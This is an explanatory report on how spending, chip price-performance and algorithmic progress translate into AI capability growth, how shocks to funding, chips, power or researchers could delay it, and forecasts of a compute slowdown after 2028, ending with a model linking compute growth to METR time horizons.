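# How growing investment affects the pace of AI progress, and which catastrophes could interrupt it

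## How spending turns into AI capability, and how a shock can interrupt it

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends a good deal on money. Developers train a model by running a huge number of calculations on text and other data to adjust the model's internal settings. The computing power this takes is the largest cost of building a leading system. Spending on it has grown fast for more than a decade, and many forecasters think this growth is a main reason capable AI is arriving this early.

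If they are right, a financial crash, a pandemic or a war that cut off AI's money, chips, electricity or people should slow the field down. A shock is a sudden event of this kind that comes from outside the normal course of AI development. The delay is how much later a capability arrives than it would have without the shock. Estimating a delay starts with working out what a dollar buys.

### From dollars to effective compute

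Researchers count the work of training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition. The total number of operations that go into training a model is its training compute, and a simple multiplication ties it to the budget:

training compute = spending × price-performance

Price-performance, the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys, rises because chipmakers keep releasing better chips. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

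Developers also learn to get the same result from fewer operations. They redesign the model, choose and clean the training data more carefully, or change the training procedure. The usual name for all this is algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes the case that much of it comes from better data. One example there is gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and scores far higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. A method that needs half the operations makes a fixed budget go twice as far, so forecasters multiply again:

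effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. If, for illustration, spending triples in a year, price-performance rises by a factor of 1.4 and algorithmic progress contributes a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4 × 3 = 12.6. If the developer instead spent the same amount as the year before, chips and algorithms would still improve, and effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. At these yearly rates, a thousandfold gain would take about 2.7 years with spending growth and about 4.8 years without it.

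The least certain number in that example is the 3 for algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that are all near a factor of 3 or 4 a year, although one of them concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. But the published estimates that Epoch AI gathered run from 1.1 to 300, including error bars, and the best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. The choice of estimate greatly affects how much spending matters. With 10 in place of 3, effective compute would still grow 14-fold a year if spending were frozen, faster than in the full example with spending tripling. Algorithmic gains also may not last. In Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool that treats investment and algorithmic efficiency as separate inputs, efficiency growth slows toward zero as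 efficiency nears a ceiling.

Even if 3 is the right number today, 4.2 may still be too high for a frozen budget, because algorithmic progress may itself need more compute. Researchers test ideas by training trial models, and the computing power they use for this is called experimental compute. Many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, so a lab that cannot afford large trials will find fewer ideas worth keeping.

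Some improvements also bring their full benefit only at large scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Part of the apparent progress from new ideas could therefore come from one old idea that became more useful as training runs grew. If slower growth in compute cut the algorithmic factor from 3 to 2, the frozen-budget figure would drop from 4.2 to 2.8.

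It is unclear how strong this dependence is. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying their results to models trained with 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points to a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. However, Davidson (2026) accepts in *Updates from METR report* that algorithmic progress might be much slower if training runs could not keep getting bigger.

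### From compute to capability

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each error leads to small changes in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. With a bigger compute budget, developers can use more parameters and more training text, and the prediction error then falls along a fairly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Smaller errors do not guarantee any particular skill, but *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study that Google DeepMind commissioned, found that once models have begun to improve at a task, more compute usually brings predictable further improvement. Among models that differ in design and data, training compute accounts for only a bit under half of the variation in scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. If every model so far does no better than guessing on a test, nobody can say how much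 more compute it would take to start improving.

Effective compute measures the inputs to a model. Many forecasters measure the resulting capability with the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do a large set of tasks and times them, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a person would need, and AI agents usually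 finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of the horizon in November. By then, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

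Using these figures to convert lost compute into lost capability requires caution. The original tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could check whether a model had succeeded. Models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

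Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also isn't equally hard at every length. Using METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizon is still the most convenient unit for a delay, partly because *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links its growth directly to growth in compute.

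### What a shock can hit

A shock can hit funding, the supply of new chips, installed compute and its power supply, or people and their knowledge. A large enough shock could hit several at once. It is useful to distinguish them because they recover at very different speeds.

Money is the easiest input to cut, because investors can change their minds in a week. *AI in 2030* lists regulation, an economic downturn and war among the outside events that could disrupt investment. But companies would still have the chips they had already bought, so a funding cut would mainly reduce purchases of new ones. Orders could resume when investors returned, provided that the factories and suppliers had survived the drop in spending.

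The flow of new chips can also stop while money is plentiful, if factories cannot produce or ship them. This flow is what buyers add in a given period. The sales in *Chip performance per dollar* add up to about $60 billion worth of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. The flow differs from the stock, or installed compute, which is all the AI chips in working order at a given time. Sales are an imperfect guide to the stock because old chips wear out and new ones may wait months for a data center.

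When Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, installed compute was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if few old chips retire, more than half of installed compute is less than a year old. If deliveries stopped for a year, every existing chip would keep running, but the world would end the year with only 43% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Flat spending would do less damage, because a company that buys the same number of chips every year owns more of them each year until the old ones start to fail.

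Physical destruction takes away compute that developers already have, and a long blackout does the same until power returns. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the 16,000 chips used to train Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. It also estimated that a major expansion of power supply takes three to five years, so lost power plants might take longer to replace than lost chips.

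Developers could partly adapt to a loss of chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single leading training run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, and a developer with fewer chips could move some from serving customers to training. Losing half the chips would therefore not necessarily halve the largest training run. But moving chips to training would leave less compute for customers, who provide some of the money for AI development.

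Finally, a shock could hit researchers and their knowledge. Researchers' pay is the largest cost of developing a model after compute. Losing researchers would lower the yearly gain from algorithms, while losing their knowledge would undo gains already made. Knowledge looks much safer than the researchers themselves. Methods spread quickly between companies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training compute. Papers, code and trained models also exist in many copies, so a disaster in one city or country would be unlikely to destroy them all. Skilled teams are harder to replace, because much of what they know about running very large training jobs is not written down.

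### How long the delay lasts

A short formula turns such losses into time. Suppose that a share s of compute survives the shock, that growth then stops for r years, and that it resumes at its old yearly factor g. Then

delay = r + ln(1/s) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The r is time spent waiting. The rest is the time it takes to grow back to the level before the shock. If half the compute is lost, growth stops for one year and g is 3, the regrowth takes ln(2)/ln(3), or about 0.63 years, and the whole delay is about 1.6 years. Every later milestone slips by the same 1.6 years.

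Exponential growth replaces destroyed compute quickly. With g still at 3, losing 90% of compute adds 2.1 years of regrowth, and losing 99% adds 4.2. Each year of halted growth adds a full year to the delay. If a shock halts growth but destroys nothing, s is 1, the logarithm is zero, and the delay is r.

Few shocks would stop growth altogether. In the illustrative example above, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold in a year of frozen spending, instead of 12.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale that is 57% of a normal year's progress, so a one-year freeze delays progress by about five months. A rush of investment afterwards could make up some of that delay.

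A shock is more worrying if growth comes back weaker, because investors stay cautious or the factories are gone. The delay is then longer for later milestones. With the same loss of half the compute and the same one-year stop, but with compute only doubling each year afterwards instead of tripling, a milestone due two years after the shock comes about 3.2 years late. One due five years after it comes about 4.9 years late, and each further year on the old schedule adds another seven months.

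## The growth of AI spending since 2012 and the forecasts that it would soon slow

Every estimate of a delay depends heavily on the baseline growth rate it assumes. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers who lose half of it can replace it in about five months, but if it grows 1.4-fold a year, replacing it takes two years. Compute has grown roughly fivefold a year for years, and one much-discussed forecast has growth slowing to 1.4-fold a year soon after 2028.

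### The record from 2012 to 2026

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11-fold a year.

Compute did not keep growing 11-fold a year. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reported that a leading model from 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular. That is about 5.3-fold growth a year over eight years, whereas 11-fold growth would have multiplied compute by roughly 200 million. If compute did grow 11-fold a year for the first five years, it grew less than fourfold in total over the next three.

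Later measurements vary less. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that it has grown 5-fold a year for leading language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

The cost of training has grown more slowly than the compute used. Cottier and colleagues estimated this cost in 2024, counting only the share of the chips' working life that each training run used up. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in this cost at 2.4-fold a year and the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. About half of the money went on the main AI chips and the rest on other hardware and energy. The current estimate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* is higher, at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 5.2-fold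 a year, close to the measured growth in compute.

Developers also trained models for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to these longer runs. But runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, partly because better methods arrive before they finish. If the trend continued, the leading runs would reach that length around 2027. Losing a third of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, would reduce it from fivefold to 2.9-fold, unless developers made up for it with more chips. Runs may already have stopped getting longer, since *AI in 2030* mentions reports that leading runs had settled at around two months.

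The leading companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the size of the largest runs of 2026 is uncertain. In July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), published on the online forum LessWrong, puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is a guess based on the number of chips that developers probably had, and it assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' top speed. If it is right, the size of the largest run grew only about 2.6-fold in a year.

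A slower rise in the record need not mean that developers had less compute. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the big companies were putting much of their compute into experiments. Grok 4 may have shown why, since it learned from more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

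Total compute per company is therefore a useful second measure. OpenAI has reported that the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI's total grew from 103,000 to 1.7 million in two years, roughly quadrupling each year. Anthropic started lower, but its spending on compute is growing faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

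### What a trillion dollars buys

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it, mostly from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers. So the money first shows up in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips.

Forecasts of that spending have been far too low. In October 2025, *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, added up the plans of eight large cloud companies. The total was more than $420 billion for 2025, about as much as in 2023 and 2024 combined, and a little over $520 billion for 2026. By May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the 2026 forecast to $830 billion, with ByteDance added as a ninth company. The October 2026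 forecast, as reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), is that the nine companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gives a similar total for the hyperscalers and forecasts that the six largest will spend more cash than they bring in during both years.

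Spending on AI can grow faster than the computing power it buys. TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60% partly because complete server systems had become more expensive, parts were scarce, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance. Prepayments count as spending immediately but add no computing power until the parts arrive. TrendForce also expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 while shipments rise by only about 36%, which would make the average server about 40% more expensive. Some of the extra money buys better machines, with more and faster chips, but some only covers higher prices caused by shortages.

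Most of the shortage is in memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that two common types of memory chip would account for 47% of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital expenditure grew 50%. Taken literally, these figures imply that spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027.

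The 68% may be too high. A May estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put servers, including their memory, at about 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data center. That total includes a few running expenses, so the two percentages aren't exactly comparable, but memory prices would still have to change the cost breakdown enormously for memory alone to pass 60%. Even if memory's share is much smaller, a good part of the 2027 increase would go to memory makers without buying more operations per second.

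Measuring computing power instead of dollars avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It did not jump in 2026 as dollar spending did. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further, though they are not statistically significant. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips, so any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations.

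Rental prices also suggest scarcity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. The 2.5-fold growth is a better guide to how fast the world could replace lost compute than the 106% growth in capital expenditure or the fourfold growth at OpenAI, which came partly from taking a larger share of the world's chips.

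### The 2022 case that scaling was nearly over

In a 2022 report, CSET predicted that deep learning would soon be unable to keep using more and more compute, and said the slowdown might already have begun. It gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and communication becomes congested when thousands of processors exchange results to train very large models. CSET left open which was the most pressing, but was almost certain that developers could not overcome all three well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth in compute.

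The argument that cost would slow growth was clearly right about the 11-fold annual trend in *AI and Compute*. With price-performance improving about 1.4-fold a year, 11-fold growth in compute means nearly eightfold growth in cost. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to about $235 billion in six years. Nobody was going to pay that in the 2020s, and growth in compute did settle at less than half the old rate.

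But CSET's own comparison of 2012 with 2020 implies growth of 5.3-fold a year, and growth since 2020 has been about 5-fold a year, so by that measure the rate has barely changed. CSET had underestimated how much companies would pay. ChatGPT came out later in 2022, revenue followed, and buyers put up the money that the report had expected to run short. Chip supply grew in response. The traffic jams between chips were a hard problem, but engineers mostly solved it, and by 2025 xAI had trained a model on a cluster of more than 100,000 chips.

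CSET also expected researchers to rely less on adding compute and more on better algorithms, better hardware and specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers did make large gains in efficiency, but they combined them with more compute, and budgets for general-purpose models kept growing. CSET had advised governments to concentrate on attracting and training researchers rather than on outspending rivals, but a government that wanted to stay near the frontier would have needed to do both.

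### Power, chips, data and latency

Even if buyers have unlimited money, they can run out of things to buy. Epoch AI examined this in 2024 by asking how large a training run would be physically possible in 2030. It considered four limits and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

| Limit | Supply Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
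| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | current types of chip cluster | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because a signal must pass through all of the model's layers in order and each round of training has to finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets a developer process more text in each round, but beyond some point the extra text teaches the model little. After that, only more rounds help, and a training run has time for a limited number of them.

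Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts to train; a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

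Epoch AI estimated that US data centers might have 30 gigawatts available for AI by 2030. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into a single run, it would have about 8 gigawatts, only slightly more than the run would need.

Two years later, power has grown faster than forecast. According to a July 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt each in 2026 rather than 2030. The shortage that raises prices most visibly is in memory chips. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside an AI processor, was limiting chip production, but it expected manufacturers' planned expansion to resolve the shortage. For now, chips seem to be limiting growth before power does, the reverse of the forecast. Power could still become the tighter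 limit, because a memory factory that opens in 2028 will supply chips that need electricity.

### Lead times and local opposition

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Edelman and Ho forecast that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer to build. xAI's Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, took only 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a project of that size. A site ten times as large, with perhaps a million chips and over a gigawatt of power, takes one to three years and sometimes more. Edelman and Ho cited Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, then due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project started.

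Longer construction times slow growth if investors want to see what one generation of systems earns before they pay for the next. If each generation is ten times as large as the last, compute grows tenfold a year when a generation takes one year to build, 3.2-fold when it takes two, and 2.2-fold when it takes three. Investors can avoid this slowdown if they are confident enough to order the next system before they see what the current one earns, but they risk a much larger loss.

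Hyperion turned out to be a poor example, because *Trends in AI* now projects that it will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two years earlier than Edelman and Ho expected. *Trends in AI* puts the usual time to build a gigawatt-scale site at 2.1 years. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI's list of planned sites had shown for July.

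The plans for 2028 are more in line with the forecast of a slowdown. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The largest planned site has 3.7 million, and because sites take two years to build, a larger one is unlikely to appear by then. That would put growth at about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.3-fold. Developers can link several sites for one training run, so the size of the largest site does not directly limit the size of runs. Still, these plans are the best evidence so far that Edelman and Ho were right to predict a slowdown, even if they expected it too early.

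Local opposition can add to these lead times. Residents in many parts of the United States now object to new data centers because they fear higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, and some communities have restricted construction. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that two utilities had also challenged Amazon's plan to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs, and wanted to limit the supply to 300 megawatts.

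A refused permit delays a data center but doesn't destroy any chips. A company with money can usually build elsewhere, though the second-best site may have a weaker grid connection or more expensive power. If many places refuse at once, the remaining sites fill up and the delays get longer. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much compute these refusals have held up so far. They probably matter more for sites due in 2028 and later than for those already under construction.

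### A slowdown after 2028

Spending could also stop growing before it reaches any physical limit. Nesov (2025) worked out the consequences in *Slowdown After 2028*, a widely read LessWrong post. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Nesov expected OpenAI to use a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips. Total computing speed would rise about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

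Improvements in price-performance account for a factor of about 1.4 of that yearly growth, and the rest has to come from increased spending. Nesov estimated the cost of the 2026 system at $22–28 billion. If the trend continued, a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which seemed borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which seemed implausible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, leading systems would become only about 1.4 times as fast each year. They would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

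One reader objected that Nesov's method assumed constant profit margins for chipmakers, which would probably shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that lower margins could cut the price of a training system by at most about 60%, a one-time gain worth 2.8 of the 22 years. The same reader also made an estimate based on chip supply instead of spending. In this estimate, each year chips get about 1.35 times as powerful for a given area of silicon, factories make about 1.65 times the area of AI chips, and one training run can use about 1.5 times as large a share of those chips. Together, these factors would multiply the computing power available to one run by about 3.3 a year.

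Two of the three factors have a ceiling. AI chips used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so output could grow quickly by taking capacity from other products. After that, it could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. A training run also cannot use more chips than exist. The reader expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year in the long run. Two quite different methods give nearly the same result, which lends the forecast some support.

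In a related argument, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the world's. To sustain fourfold growth, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not predict a sudden stop, because compute would still grow if spending stayed flat.

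Nesov's forecast is not yet due, but it depends mainly on whether AI earns enough, and revenue growth in 2026 has pointed away from a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue (their current rate of sales extended over a year) of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). The $770 billion training system also looks less implausible than it did. It would have cost more than the total capital expenditure of TrendForce's eight cloud companies in 2025, but only about half of what the nine expect to spend in 2027, though that is still a large share for one company's system.

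Nesov's newer estimates, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, imply a milder slowdown. The largest runs grow from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028, almost fourfold a year, and then to 10^29 in 2030, a little over twofold a year. Growth slows but stays well above 1.4-fold a year, and any effect on capability would probably come later than the slowdown itself.

The newer post also revises an argument about data. Efficient modern models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, and experiments suggest that such models need several times as much text to use their compute well. Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion distinct tokens of usable data exist, which is just enough for the 2026 run, at an estimated 160 trillion, but far short of the 900 trillion that the 2028 run would ideally use. Developers can repeat data a few times with little loss, and Nesov expects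 them to combine repetition with larger models. Epoch AI is more optimistic in *AI in 2030*, mainly because models can now generate much of their own training data by attempting problems with checkable answers. Public evidence does not settle who is right, and may not until developers have trained the 2028 models.

### The projection for 2030 against the data of 2026

Unlike these forecasts, *AI in 2030* extends the trends and then looks for reasons they might break. It projects that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a shorter version, adds that the cluster for such a run would cost over $100 billion. It responds to six reasons to expect a slowdown, including disappointing results from scaling, a shortage of data or power, and investors losing patience. It finds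 little sign of any of the six, but doesn't rule any out.

The projection has held so far, and it requires slower growth than the recent trend. To go from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 10^29 in 2030, training compute would have to grow about 2.9-fold a year. If it kept growing fivefold a year, the 2030 run would be about 15 times larger than projected.

The hardware looks attainable too. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the less precise arithmetic that developers increasingly use for training. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^29 FLOP would occupy about 14 million H100-equivalents for three and a half months. A developer that committed a quarter of its compute to the run would need 56 million in total. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If that number doubled every year, which is half its recent annual growth factor, it would reach 56 million at the end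 of 2030. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate of worldwide chip sales, it would reach 56 million in late 2029.

A $100 billion data center is also not far off. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, so $100 billion pays for about 2.6 gigawatts, while the largest sites of 2026 are close to one. High memory prices will push the cost past $100 billion sooner, and the money will buy less compute. *AI in 2030* assumed that the leading developers' revenue would keep tripling each year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026.

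A developer that owns enough chips for a training run of 10^29 FLOP may still choose not to do one. *AI in 2030* forecast that companies would keep dividing their compute fairly evenly between training and serving customers, and OpenAI's roughly equal split in 2025 between research and customers is consistent with that. But Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of the models it released. If that continues, total compute could grow as forecast while the largest training run ends up smaller than forecast.

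## A model in which AI progress slows in step with computing power

A slowdown in compute matters only to the extent that it slows the growth of AI capability. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a short mathematical model of that link. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. They had gradual slowdowns in mind, but the same equations can describe a sudden one.

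Progress slows more in this model than in the earlier illustration of a spending freeze, in which algorithms kept improving threefold a year. Here, algorithmic improvement slows too, because the model assumes that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Most of the disagreement about the model is about that assumption.

### Two trends and two equations

Between 2019 and 2025, METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute grew roughly exponentially over about the same years, at nearly the same rate. R&D compute includes training and experiments but not serving customers. OpenAI does not publish this figure, so Whitfill and colleagues estimated its spending from its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP. The conversion took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI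 used, what they cost and how intensively it used them.

The model has two equations. In the first, capability depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute makes discoveries come twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s to describe how research drives economic growth, usually with the number of researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use compute instead, partly because compute plausibly limits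 AI research and partly because this keeps the mathematics simple.

### Deriving the rule

Let g stand for the growth rate of a quantity on a logarithmic scale, so that when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent. The first equation then gives

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

To find g(A), divide the second equation by A. With k as a constant,

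g(A) = k × E^λ / A^β

This growth rate tends to settle down. When A rises very fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and the fraction shrinks, which slows A. When A rises slowly, the fraction grows and A speeds up. The rate stops changing once top and bottom grow equally fast, that is, when β × g(A) = λ × g(E). So in the long run

g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

and algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing.

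Whitfill and colleagues also assume that developers split R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as the total, R, and substituting gives

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

In the data, g(Y) and g(R) were both constant, and λ and β are constant by assumption, so γ must also have been constant, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, the multiplier on g(R) never changes, and time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

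Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from separate work on OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, so a seven-month doubling time requires R&D compute to grow about 3.8-fold a year.

Going from tasks that last one working day (8 hours) to tasks that last one working month (about 167 hours) is a 21-fold increase, or 4.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, this takes about 31 months. If compute growth is halved, each doubling takes 14 months and the same increase takes about 61 months.

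### Short freezes and long ones

The rule describes the long-run growth rate, which progress would take time to reach after a sudden shock. Suppose spending freezes and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, through better chips, instead of 3.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the earlier growth rate. The time horizon would eventually grow at a quarter of its old pace, and each further year of the freeze would then add nine months of delay.

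The first year of the freeze would be milder, because researchers would still have all the experimental compute they had before and ideas would not suddenly become much harder to find. With λ set to 1 for illustration, the full equations give about 47% of a normal year's progress in that year. This is a delay of a little over six months, close to the five months in the earlier illustration.

Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition because they expect it to be half over within months. That is reasonable while compute grows quickly, but the transition takes longer when compute growth slows. In this example, its half-life rises from about six months to about two years. The simple rule therefore works well for a long slowdown but probably overstates how much a brief one would slow AI progress.

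Developers could also change how they split compute between training and experiments. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of R&D compute. If a developer with a fixed total doubled that share, its next model would have twice the training compute, while experiments would lose only a ninth of theirs. By the model's formulas, the time horizon would be about 30% longer. If time horizons double every seven months, that is less than three months of progress. Repeating the shift would be harder, because each further doubling would take more compute from experiments.

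### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, a chart of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should show a straight line for models built with the same algorithms, with the same slope for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes, trained by nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute.

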